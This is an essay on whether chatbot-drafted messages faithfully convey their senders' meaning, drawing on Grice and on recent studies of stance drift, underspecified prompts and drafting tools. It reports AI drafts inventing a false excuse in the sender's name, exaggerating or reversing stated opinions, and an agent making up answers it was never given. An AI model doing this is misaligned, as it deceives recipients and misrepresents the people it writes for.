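# Whether chatbot-drafted messages convey what their senders mean

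## What a sender means and how a draft can miss it

Many people now use chatbots to write or reword their emails, texts and posts. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can turn a one-line request into a fluent message within seconds. The sender is the person in whose name the message goes out, even if someone or something else worded it. The recipient may still misunderstand what the sender meant, even when the message is fluent.

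Take a small case. Priya has asked a colleague to take her shift on Friday. The colleague can't, and types into a chatbot: "Tell Priya I can't take her Friday shift." A model might return a curt draft:

> Hi Priya, I can't take your Friday shift. You'll need to ask someone else.

Or it might return a warm one:

> Hi Priya! Thanks so much for thinking of me. Unfortunately I have a family commitment on Friday, so it doesn't look like I'll be able to take your shift. Always happy to help another time, though!

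Both drafts contain the fact the worker asked for. After reading the curt one, Priya would start looking for someone else and might feel a little stung. After reading the warm one, she might wait a day in case the family commitment moves, and she would probably ask the same colleague again next month, though the worker typed nothing about a family or next month.

### The layers of an intention

Suppose the worker has already done six shifts this week and is too tired for a seventh. They like Priya, and they want her to find cover in good time. Their intention, meaning what they want her to understand, has several parts, and each draft gets some of them right.

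| Layer | What the worker intends | Curt draft | Warm draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | I can't take the Friday shift | Same | Same |
| Stance (the position on the claim, and how firm it is) | Definitely not | Definitely not | Probably not |
| Emphasis (what matters most) | Ask someone else soon | Ask someone else | Thanks and regret |
| Attitude to Priya | Friendly | Cool | Very friendly |
| Purpose | Priya finds cover, and the two stay on good terms | Helps with the cover | Helps with the good terms |
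| Reasons | Tired after six shifts | None | A family commitment that does not exist |

A message is faithful if its recipient would understand from it what the sender meant, with nothing important added, left out or given different emphasis. Neither draft meets this standard, though a quick fact-check would catch only the family commitment.

Changing one layer can also change another. "It doesn't look like I'll be able to" is a polite way to refuse, but it also makes the refusal sound less settled. A worker who asks for a friendlier version of the curt draft may therefore get a weaker refusal too. Leaving out a reason is often harmless, since plenty of people would rather not explain that they are tired. But an invented reason is a false statement in the worker's name, and Priya may well ask on Monday how the family occasion went.

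### Speaker meaning

Philosophers usually start from the British philosopher Paul Grice's account of what it is to mean something by an utterance. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, developed it through cases that fall short. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to believe something, but he has not told the detective anything. The audience must at least recognise the intention, but even that is not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever he intended.

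Grice identified what else meaning requires by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A husband who sees a photograph of another man being overfamiliar with his wife will reach a conclusion about them even if he thinks he came across the photograph by accident. He will reach the same conclusion from a drawing of the scene only if he thinks the artist was trying to inform him and not just doodling. On Grice's account, to mean something is to intend an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention".

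The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of an oncoming driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. You work out that she must want you to believe your lights are off, and you take her wanting this as a reason to believe it.

Priya is in the same position. She can't see how tired her colleague is. She believes the colleague can't come because she takes the message as the colleague's attempt to tell her so. To judge anything else, such as how firm the refusal is or whether the colleague minded being asked, she has only the wording and what she already knows of the person. If a model chose the wording, she is inferring the colleague's intentions from choices the colleague never made.

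Grice also separated what a sentence means in general from what a particular speaker means by it on an occasion. Much ordinary communication relies on this difference through what Grice called conversational implicature, which is what a hearer works out from the way someone put a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Grice's example of a driver who mentions being low on petrol and a companion who replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were shut, so the driver infers that it is open. The companion can cancel the inference by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

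The warm draft has an implicature of this kind. "It doesn't look like I'll be able to" suggests that the plan could still change. The worker could rule that out by adding "so please don't wait for me", but they would first have to notice the suggestion in a sentence they hadn't written.

Grice's account is in one respect narrower than a sender needs, because it counts only the primary intention as meaning. By this rule, if a speaker gives someone information to get them to do something, that action isn't part of what the speaker meant. So the worker means that they can't take the shift, and Priya's finding cover is a further effect unless the message asks her to find someone. This may be the right definition for philosophy of language. But the worker would still consider the message a failure if Priya understood every word and went on waiting, so purpose belongs among the layers.

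Grice did not think that speakers consciously plan every utterance, but he held that when they do form an explicit plan, it is strong evidence of what they meant. It isn't conclusive, because someone who has announced an unusual use of a word may slip back into the usual one. A prompt to a chatbot is something like an explicit plan with little detail. The worker's eight words specify the claim and leave nearly everything else in the table open, and the worker may have had no settled view on some of those points before the draft appeared.

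### Four ways a model can enter a message

Drafting messages with a chatbot is a form of AI-mediated communication. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) define this as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to accomplish that person's goals. They exclude asking a voice assistant about the weather, since the assistant represents nobody, and they also exclude software that ranks a news feed. Of the dimensions they use to classify these systems, the two that matter most for fidelity are magnitude, which is how much of the message the system changes, and autonomy, which is how far it acts without the sender's supervision.

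Those dimensions separate four arrangements, and the worker could answer Priya by any of them.

In drafting, a model writes the message from a prompt before the sender has written a full version. A model wrote both replies to Priya this way.

In polishing, a model rewords a message that the sender has already written. The worker might type "cant do fri sorry, done 6 already, try Tom?" and ask for something nicer. This message already gives the true reason and a helpful suggestion, but the model may drop or weaken them.

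When Priya's request arrives, a mail program with suggested replies offers a few ready-made answers to tap. The sender can choose one, edit it or ignore them all, so Hancock and colleagues credit the sender with substantial agency. But the choices are few and may be skewed. Hancock and colleagues cite an early study of text messaging by Hohenstein and Jung in which the suggestions were overly positive, such as "sounds great!". Suggestions like these are of little use to a sender who wants to refuse.

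Finally, an agent can write and send messages by itself. The worker has told it once to handle shift requests, and Priya receives an answer that the worker has never read. In 2020 Hancock and colleagues expected agents to do this for birthday wishes, scheduling and even online dating, and compared it to a principal delegating authority. If the agent makes up a family commitment, nobody can remove it before the message is sent. In the other arrangements the sender can at least read the text first, though approving the model's wording may not make it the sender's own message.

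In practice, people use chatbots in more varied ways than this. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave 55 people a chatbot to use however they liked while they wrote an essay. Some asked it to suggest ideas or review what they had written. Others wrote the opening paragraph and had it write the rest, or had it write the whole essay. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate their essay at all.

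The best public figures on how much chatbot use is writing cover only ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026, updated 26 October) samples messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 from accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which examines the underlying spreadsheets, reports that writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. Practical guidance has been a larger category than writing in ChatGPT in every month since March 2025 and now stands at 28.1%, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe help with writing as the most common use of language models.

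A fifth of requests is still a great many, but it is a poor estimate of how many messages people send in a model's words. The figure includes too much, because "writing" in these data covers translation, summaries and fiction as well as personal communication and the editing of text that the user supplies. It also misses some messages, because OpenAI leaves out enterprise accounts, where much office email is presumably written, and the data don't cover writing tools inside other companies' mail programs. A language model sorts a million messages a month into these categories, and no person reads them. Rijo also cautions in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) that the new series does not line up exactly with OpenAI's 2025 figures, because the company restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample.

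### Measuring what nobody can observe

Nobody can observe a sender's intention directly, so researchers test whether a draft is faithful by comparing it with something they can observe and use as a proxy for the intention.

Researchers can assign the intention in advance. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model a debating proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and had it write a short argument from that stance. A second call to the same model, with no access to the first, then read the argument and picked the stance it seemed to express. With 112 propositions, five stances and 100 repetitions, that makes 56,000 trials for each model, and in every one the researchers know what the message was supposed to convey. However, no one actually holds the assigned stance. A real opponent of a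 fuel tax has reasons, and a degree of conviction that may fall between "Disagree" and "Disagree strongly". The method also measures only stance, and Liu and colleagues leave tone, framing and emphasis to future work. In the case of Priya's shift, it could distinguish a firm no from a hesitant one, but it would not catch an invented family commitment.

The sender's own earlier text is a more natural benchmark, at least for polishing. Abdulhai and colleagues took essays in which 86 university students had given their own opinions on self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had three models edit the essays and measured how far the results moved from the originals. But a first draft may not fully express what its writer meant. If "cant do fri sorry" sounds colder than the worker feels, a warmer version is closer to what the worker meant but further from the original text, so it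 would count as damage if judged by its distance from that text.

Abdulhai and colleagues therefore added a comparison with what people write unaided. The students had revised their own essays after feedback from an expert, and the models received the same essays and feedback, so the human revision shows roughly what the writer would have done alone. But the student might have revised the essay in other ways, and a person who writes with difficulty may express themselves less well alone than with help. For the new essays, on whether money leads to happiness, the researchers randomly assigned 45 people to work without a model and compared them with the 55 who had one. This supports conclusions about the groups, but not about what any one person who had a model would have written without it. The 55 also decided for themselves how heavily to rely on the model, so the heavy users may have differed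 from the control group from the start, for instance in how much they cared about the question.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked writers about their essays afterwards. Heavy users rated their essays as significantly less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with them, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a draft conveys what its sender means. More fundamentally, the draft may have changed the view that the sender now checks it against. A worker who reads "always happy to help another time" in a draft, for example, may come to believe it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing alongside an opinionated model shifted the writers' own views.

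The remaining stand-in for what a sender means is what readers understand. It comes closest to Grice's picture of a speaker who aims to be understood, but it includes the reader's mistakes. Nine people, working without AI help, read 100 of the arguments that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had written for Liu and colleagues about whether to abandon the use of AI. A single reader's label matched the majority's 74% of the time, which slightly overstates agreement because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority. GPT-5.4 as a reader matched the human majority only 47% of the time, so when a study uses a model to read the results, part of the apparent distortion may come from the model's reading. The human test covered only one proposition, and its readers didn't know the supposed speaker. Priya does know her colleague, and she may be aware that the colleague always sounds curt in texts and discount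 it.

These stand-ins for what a sender means err in different directions. Measuring a draft's distance from an earlier text counts improvements as errors, while asking senders whether they are satisfied misses changes to what they would have said if they are happy with the result. A finding that holds under both kinds of test is therefore stronger evidence than one that rests on either alone.

Asking the sender more questions before drafting would help. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) proposes that a model interview the sender and turn the answers into a structured record, which the sender then checks. A worker who answered "Is the no final?" and "Do you want to give a reason?" would supply much of what the eight-word prompt left out. In the paper's proposed evaluation, an expert plays the author of an existing document, so the document again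 stands in for what its author meant, and anything the author meant but never wrote down is lost. Interviews with real senders would avoid that problem, although a question such as "Is the no final?" may lead the worker to decide something they had no view on before.

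## What a short prompt leaves for the model to decide

A worker who types "Tell Priya I can't take her Friday shift" knows how the week has gone, how friendly the two of them are, and how much trouble an empty shift would cause, but the prompt includes none of this. The model still has to write a complete message, so it decides whatever the worker left open, including the length, the tone, and whether to give a reason.

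Researchers call this problem underspecification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent results remain possible. For example, the curt and warm replies to Priya both did what the prompt asked.

### Six open choices

The Friday message leaves at least six choices open, and each has three plausible options.

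| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Something vague | Tired after six shifts |
| Apology | None | A quick "sorry" | A full apology |
| Alternative | None | Suggest asking Tom | Offer a swap |
| Finality | Definitely not | Probably not | Ask me again on Thursday |
| Warmth | Cool | Friendly | Very warm |
| Length | One line | A few sentences | A long paragraph |

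Three options for each of six choices give 3⁶ = 729 possible messages, before counting differences in wording. If all 729 are equally likely, picking one takes log₂ 729, or about 9.5 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The worker would therefore have to answer nine or ten well-chosen questions. The prompt contains answers to hardly any of them. "I can't" suggests a firm refusal, but the warm draft softened it.

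A model does much better than picking at random. If its guess on each choice matches what the worker wants 70% of the time, and the matches are independent, all six will match about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). For all six to match half the time, each guess would have to be right about 89% of the time.

The 12% depends heavily on the six guesses being independent, but preferences tend to go together. Someone who wants a warm message probably also wants an apology in it, so a model that gets one right will often get the other right. If the six guesses were always right or wrong together, the whole message would match 70% of the time. If the errors were spread out so that every message had at least one, no message would match completely. In all three cases, an average of 1.8 of the six guesses are wrong. Some wrong guesses matter more than others. Priya would barely notice an extra sentence but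 could lose a day over a "probably not".

The 70% is invented for the example. Yang and colleagues measured something similar for prompts that software developers write. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated ten of one task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. "Make the refusal final if Priya might otherwise wait" also applies only in certain circumstances.

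These figures probably overstate how well a model can guess what one particular sender wants. Yang and colleagues kept requirements that at least one of three annotators thought important, so many of the requirements are things most people would want. The guesses were also unstable. When a new version of a model came out, its success at meeting a requirement was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% if the prompt left that requirement unstated. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made its output 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A sender who has learned what to expect from a chatbot may therefore find that an update has changed the parts of their messages they left unspecified.

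Stating everything in the prompt only partly solves the problem. Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19% as they added requirements, because the models had difficulty following them all. Newer models should handle long instructions better than the ones they tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025. But no model, however capable, can infer from an eight-word prompt that the worker has already done six shifts.

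### Where the guesses come from

A model's guesses come mainly from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Polite refusals in that text usually contain thanks, regret and a reason, so the model is likely to include them when a prompt asks for a refusal. In the second stage, annotators compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reply they prefer.

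An annotator who compares two refusals has never met Priya or the worker, so they can judge only whether a message looks considerate and complete. This favours wording that would be acceptable from almost anyone. Together the two stages produce the model's default register, the tone and phrasing it uses when the prompt doesn't call for another. They may also explain the invented family commitment, since a refusal looks more complete with a reason and the annotator can't know that the reason is false.

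Language models' default tone is recognisable enough that people correct it out of habit. One participant in *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on drafting difficult emails, said that the models always begin with "I hope this message finds you well". The participant replaced it with a personal greeting every time, but the software never carried the change over to later drafts.

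A model may also have information about what a sender wants and fail to use it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair ended in the same words, but one opened by showing that the sender was proud and wanted acknowledgement, and the other opened by asking for blunt criticism. Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity just before it replies. In six open-weight models, the probe distinguished the two intentions perfectly, even in phrasings it had not been trained on, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When the opening only hinted at the intention, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time.

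The replies were less reliable. When a sender wanted acknowledgement, three of the six models respected that only 57% to 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three respected it 82% to 93% of the time. Explicitly telling one of the weaker models what the sender wanted raised its rate from 65% to 93%, but a vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%.

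Kwon tested models on replying to a sender's message, not on drafting one for the sender. The models were also small by current standards, and the failure didn't clearly appear in the two largest (14 billion and 32 billion parameters). If the result carries over to drafting, a prompt like "friendly, but the answer is final" should work better than "make it sound right for Priya". That wouldn't help with the six shifts, because the prompt contains no clue to them.

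### Getting more from the sender

People find it hard to supply the missing detail themselves. Yao and colleagues watched eight regular email users write 24 difficult messages with existing tools, on subjects such as asking for a raise or ending a collaboration. Some wrote long prompts but still left out something important. One called the recipient a "best friend" without explaining the history that made the friendship close. Others typed a single label such as "polite" and got a kind of politeness they hadn't meant.

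Yao and colleagues responded by building PersonaMail, which starts from a plain statement of the task. It then shows a panel of factors from the team's review of 97 papers, including how well the two people know each other, which of them has more power and how urgent the matter is. The user picks a suggested answer for each factor or writes one. After drafting the email, the system divides it into parts such as the greeting and the justification, and the user can change the approach to one part without regenerating the rest. For example, the worker could change the justification from a family commitment to "no reason given" and keep the greeting as it is.

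Sixteen people wrote an email with Google's Gemini chatbot and Gmail, and then used PersonaMail, which ran on the same Gemini model.

| Average | Gemini and Gmail | PersonaMail, first use |
|---|---|---|
| Factors considered | 2.62 | 10.87 |
| Words typed or selected before the draft | 112 | 172 |
| Time spent before the draft | 6 min 2 s | 10 min 21 s |
| Time spent revising | 9 min 22 s | 7 min 30 s |
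| User's rating of the first draft, out of 7 | 4.31 | 5.81 |
| User's rating after revision, out of 7 | 6.12 | 6.94 |

The ordinary prompts were fourteen times as long as the worker's and still touched on fewer than three factors, so a longer prompt doesn't necessarily cover more of the open choices. The ratings are weaker evidence, partly because everyone used Gemini first and so came to PersonaMail with practice. Yao and colleagues chose this order because they worried, reasonably, that people who had seen the panel would write better ordinary prompts. Participants also rated their own emails, and no recipient was asked what the emails conveyed. The gap between the two systems roughly halved after revision, which suggests that people can fix much of what is wrong with a poor first draft if they spend nine minutes on it.

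Hardly anyone would spend ten minutes describing a refused shift. PersonaMail reduces the effort by letting users save a set of answers as an "anchor" for a type of recipient or situation, which it then adapts to the next email. With anchors, users changed an average of only 1.59 factors per email, and the total time fell to just under nine minutes, compared with more than fifteen for Gemini. Some of that saving must come from practice, since the later emails resembled the first. Saved context also suits some choices better than others. An anchor for colleagues the worker likes would get the warmth about right for Priya, but whether the refusal is final depends on the particular Friday. Old messages that a sender pastes in as style samples have the same limitation.

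### Clarifying questions

A chatbot could ask the worker about the reason and the finality. If the worker answered and the draft followed those answers, only four guesses would remain. If each had a 70% chance of being right, the chance of a complete match would double to 24%.

Models seldom ask clarifying questions unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise a question as ambiguous when told to judge it, yet rarely asked for clarification when told to answer it. The paper points to training that rewards replies annotators rate as helpful, the same training that shapes the default register. Adding retrieved documents made the models even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A mail program that supplies the whole thread with Priya could have the same effect, even if the thread doesn't include the worker's reason for refusing. *LLMs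 Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an analysis of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions.

Asking the user for missing details helps on tasks with a right answer. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) presents a method for working out what a prompt for a given task needs to include. When a model used those guidelines to ask for missing details, its success rate on deliberately incomplete problems rose by 33 percentage points in programming and 14 in mathematics. A programmer can check the code by running it, but the worker has to read the draft and notice that "it doesn't look like I'll be able to" is too weak.

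Questions might also make people read the draft less carefully. A worker who has just told a chatbot that the answer is final has some reason to assume the draft makes this clear, and might skim it. One PersonaMail user described answering the questions very carefully the first time, only checking quickly the second, and trusting the system more by the third.

A model can also lose details when it turns the sender's interview answers into text. In LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), an interview system proposed by Rafi and colleagues, the recipient questions a model-based agent that answers from a record of the sender's interview, instead of reading a finished message. In a preliminary test on five published computer science papers, the record captured abstracts and main contributions with about 85% to 90% accuracy, but detailed methods and statistics with only 60% to 70%. A statement like "we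 achieved 94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy was achieved". When Rafi and colleagues processed one transcript ten times at different settings, a limitation the interviewee had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten records.

The agent that dealt with recipients did worse when it lacked information. Rafi and colleagues asked it 50 questions, and when the record did not contain the answer, it made up a plausible one 31% of the time. If Priya asked such an agent whether her colleague could do Saturday instead, she might get a confident yes that the colleague had never given. The test was small and used a single implementation, so the exact percentages mean little for other systems. But checking the record does not protect a sender from this problem, because the made-up answers concern things the record leaves out.

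### Learning from edits

Senders also reveal what they want when they correct a draft. If the worker deletes the family commitment and cuts the exclamation marks, a system could learn from the change without asking anything. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from edits. A model can learn to imitate the edited version. It can learn that the edited version is better than the draft, which allows that the user may have improved the text without making it ideal. Or it can learn to predict how much editing each draft will need and aim for drafts that need less.

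These methods have different strengths, so Misra and colleagues trained several versions of a model and used a rule that tries each one and increasingly favours whichever one's drafts need the least editing. This combination did better than the individual methods across a range of settings. However, the users were simulated, with preferences the researchers had assigned, so the experiment didn't test how well real edits reveal what real senders want.

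Their mathematics also helps to explain why a default register is hard to shift. They want a model that needs little editing but stays close to the original model, because a small set of edits is a poor basis for changing everything. The best compromise gives each draft a probability proportional to

p₀ × exp(−c/β),

where p₀ is the draft's probability under the original model, c is the expected amount of editing, and β sets how strongly the new model is held to the old one. Suppose the original model is nine times as likely to write the warm reply to Priya as the curt one. The two become equally likely only when the warm reply costs the worker β × ln 9, or about 2.2β, more editing than the curt one. With less difference than that, the model will go on writing the warm reply more often, even though this worker keeps correcting it.

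The amount of editing is a rough measure of what went wrong with a draft. Misra and colleagues count how many fragments of words the user inserted, deleted or replaced. By that count, removing "family" from "a family commitment" is a much smaller correction than rewriting a harmless greeting. A draft the user leaves alone counts as perfect, although the user may have been in a hurry.

*Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of doctors' changes to drafted clinical notes, warns against treating every edit as a correct example to learn from. An edited text can also preserve the draft's mistakes. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives the example of a simulated user who wanted a summary for young children and received one laid out as questions and answers. The user's edited version kept that layout even though it wasn't part of what the user wanted, so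 a system that learned from the edit would treat it as a preference.

PersonaMail leaves less for the model to decide by asking users why they changed a draft. It stores the reason with the old and new wording, and offers the same correction later as a one-click "Quick Fix". Quick Fix accounted for about a third of all revisions in the later emails. One user toned down the gratitude in an email to a supervisor and saved the change as a way to express appreciation concisely without overdoing it. The user would have found it hard to put that preference in a prompt before seeing a draft that got it wrong.

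### Sending the prompt instead

Some recipients would rather read the prompt than the draft. In *To the three different people who sent me chatbot emails today*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) replied to all three in one line: "Just send me your goddamn prompt." The blog post *The human input is more interesting* relays the computer scientist Clayton Ramsey's fuller argument that the output has less substance than the prompt.

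There is a good argument behind the irritation. If the model has only the prompt to go on, its draft can't contain more information about what the sender wants than the prompt did. The draft has more words, and Priya can't tell which of them reflect her colleague's decisions. The prompt would at least show her that the colleague had said nothing about a family or about next month. Rafi and colleagues also complain that it is wasteful for senders to have one model inflate a few points into polished prose and for recipients to have another compress it back, with a chance of distortion each time.

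Two writers quoted in *just posting some prompts* give further reasons to share the prompt. Jacob Falkovich observes that a model writes well enough if you tell it exactly what you want to say, to whom and why, but by then you have written something the reader might as well see. Byrne Hobart would like the prompt so that his own chatbot can write the essay to suit his interests. Both are talking about published writing, where the prompt may contain a whole argument, while the worker's prompt contains only one fact.

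The main objection to posting prompts in place of finished writing is that a prompt is written for a machine. After *just posting some prompts*, its author published several, which include software commands such as "/new-project" and instructions like "Make tables etc." For many of the projects, the original prompt was lost and only a specification that a model had written from it survived. In *What if I, literally, just show you the prompt?*, another writer considers posting prompts instead of essays and concludes that writing directly for readers works better because they can understand it with less effort.

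The prompt for a personal message may also contain things the recipient was never supposed to read. "Tell Priya I can't take her Friday shift" would merely be odd if Priya received it. But a worker might write a more careful prompt, such as "I'm worn out and a bit annoyed that she asked me again, but I like her, so keep it friendly". This would give the model far more information about the worker's state of mind and help it produce a better draft, but it would also reveal to Priya an annoyance that the worker had decided to keep private. In Grice's terms, the worker intends the model to use the annoyance but does not intend Priya to recognise it, so it is not part of what the worker means to tell her.

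The worker could write a message this short to Priya directly. "Can't do Friday, sorry, I've done six already. Try Tom?" is only a few words longer than the original prompt, and it settles all six choices. Writing directly is harder for people who are using a second language, or who have to refuse a manager and can't find a tactful way to put it. The model's wording is useful to them, and they would lose it by sending the prompt instead.

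## Whether the sender's opinion survives drafting

Suppose the manager asks staff what they think of a rule against last-minute shift swaps. Priya's colleague mildly supports it and asks a chatbot for a short reply that says so. Unlike the prompt about Friday, this one includes the sender's stance. The reply could still make the sender sound strongly in favor of the rule, or even opposed to it. Liu and colleagues use the term "stance drift" for a difference between the stance the sender specified and the one someone reads in the finished text.

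### Writing a stance and reading it back

Liu and colleagues tested nine models on the same 112 propositions. In each test, one call to a model wrote an argument for an assigned stance, and a second call inferred the stance from that argument. The argument could be at most 100 words long and could not mention the stance's label.

The results for each proposition form a transition matrix, a five-by-five table of probabilities. Each row is a stance the researchers assigned, and each column is a stance the second call could pick. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that an argument written for stance i comes back as stance j, so every row adds up to 1. If stances never drifted, the diagonal would contain only 1s. The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the average of the diagonal:

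SPR = (P₁₁ + P₂₂ + P₃₃ + P₄₄ + P₅₅) / 5

Picking at random would give 0.2. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best at 0.686, while the newer GPT-5.4 managed only 0.593. These are GPT-5.4's results, averaged over the propositions:

| Assigned stance | Same stance | Same side, different strength | Wrong side, or no longer neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
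| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 7.6% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | 29.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The first column gives the SPR: (0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593.

That sounds as if GPT-5.4 gets the sender's opinion wrong four times in ten, but most of the errors concern only its strength. In 32.8% of all trials a mild opinion became a strong one on the same side, which Liu and colleagues call polarization. In another 0.2% a strong opinion became a mild one, which they call moderation. Adding both to the SPR gives 0.593 + 0.328 + 0.002 = 0.923, so the sender's side, or their neutrality, survived about 92% of the time. (The 92% is a calculation from the paper's table.)

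The SPR also gives the five stances equal weight, which hides how much the result depends on the strength of the sender's opinion. Strong opinions survived 99% of the time, but mild ones only 14%. GPT-5.4 would convey the opinions of someone with strong views on everything almost perfectly, but it would usually make the worker who mildly supports the swap rule seem strongly in favour.

Older models made worse mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had an SPR of 0.438, and it flipped the stance from one side to the other in 18% of all trials, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5.4. When the assigned stance was "Disagree strongly", GPT-3.5-turbo flipped it a third of the time. By the same calculation as before, its drafts kept the sender's side or neutrality only 68% of the time.

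The SPR penalizes an "agree" that becomes "agree strongly" as much as one that becomes "disagree strongly". Meta's Llama 3.3 70B therefore scores 0.683, well above GPT-5.4, although it flips stances almost four times as often. Most senders would presumably rather have their opinion exaggerated than reversed.

### Whether the exaggeration is real

A short argument may not be able to show the difference between "agree" and "agree strongly". In one trial, a model argued for protecting Antarctica because of its scientific value and biodiversity, but someone who merely agreed could give the same reasons. People often signal a mild opinion by saying "on balance" or by conceding something to the other side, but neither is a fixed convention. The prompt also ruled out the simplest method, naming the stance.

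Liu and colleagues reply that if strength were just hard to read, the errors would go both ways, but polarization was more common than moderation in all nine models. This is good evidence against random misreading. But suppose readers treat any one-sided argument as a strong opinion unless it contains a concession. Mild opinions would then look exaggerated far more often than strong ones looked weak, even if the writing was a reasonable way to express mild agreement.

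The reader in the main experiment was also a model, so Liu and colleagues used their nine human readers to separate writing errors from reading errors. These people read 100 arguments, 20 for each stance, about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". The researchers counted a writing error when the human majority label differed from the assigned stance, and a reading error when GPT-5.4's label differed from the human majority label.

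Writing and reading both caused drift, but for different stances. The people labelled all 20 "Disagree" arguments correctly, while GPT-5.4 labelled all 20 "Disagree strongly", so that exaggeration came entirely from the reading. For "Agree", the drift came from the writing, since the people judged that all 20 arguments disagreed with the proposition. One began "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully". Of the 20 neutral arguments, five lost their neutrality in the writing, and GPT-5.4 read 13 differently from the people.

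The flipped arguments fit a pattern that Liu and colleagues noticed elsewhere. Models sometimes confuse cautious support with opposition, and they have trouble with negatives and propositions containing words like "ban". A chatbot may therefore have trouble drafting a message for a worker who mildly supports a rule against shift swaps.

One proposition is too few to establish where drift usually comes from, and this one was unusual. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 flipped only 7.6% of "Agree" arguments and exaggerated 77.7%. The nine people saw 20 flips and no exaggerated "Agree" arguments, so we can't tell from their labels whether the most common error with that stance comes from writing or reading. If the "Disagree" result held for other propositions, human recipients would notice much less exaggeration than the SPR implies. A recipient who has a model summarise their messages could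 still get the exaggerated version.

### Asking the model to check its work

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model with an SPR of 0.570. They reversed the order of the five options, asked the reader five times with the options shuffled, added worked examples to the prompts, and told the reader to choose a stance in words before converting it to a letter. None of these changed the SPR by more than about 0.02.

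They had more success with GPT-5.4. First they added an instruction, which they call reflection, to compare the argument with the assigned stance and revise the argument if the two didn't match. Then they told the model to make this comparison as an impartial third party. Finally, they kept that instruction and set the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering, to medium.

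| GPT-5.4 | SPR | Polarization | "Agree" flipped | "Neutral" preserved | Side or neutrality survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.593 | 32.8% | 7.6% | 70.3% | 92.3% |
| Reflection | 0.613 | 28.3% | 19.2% | 69.9% | 89.8% |
| Third-person reflection | 0.637 | 24.0% | 25.2% | 72.1% | 88.0% |
| Third-person reflection, medium reasoning | 0.775 | 11.9% | 1.0% | 60.7% | 91.3% |

Reflection alone reduced the exaggeration but made many more mild supporters appear opposed. Perhaps the model added too many concessions when making arguments milder. Medium reasoning effort removed most of these reversals and preserved mild opinions about 69% of the time, but the share of neutral arguments that stayed neutral fell from 72.1% to 60.7%.

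The last column, also calculated from the paper's tables, shows that drafts were no more likely than by default to preserve the sender's side or neutrality. They improved only in matching the strength of the sender's opinion. That improvement would still be well worth having for a worker with a mild opinion, but someone who wanted to set out both sides of the question would do better with the default.

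The changes applied to both the writing and the reading, so some of the gain may come from more careful reading. A sender can raise their own chatbot's reasoning effort, but that won't make Priya's manager read more carefully.

### Real senders and human readers

A real sender could also give the model their reasons, which might show how strongly they feel.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, tested this with real opinions and human readers. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK each responded to three political propositions by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their main reasons as bullet points and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the writer could edit it. Other participants rated the human and AI-assisted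 paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

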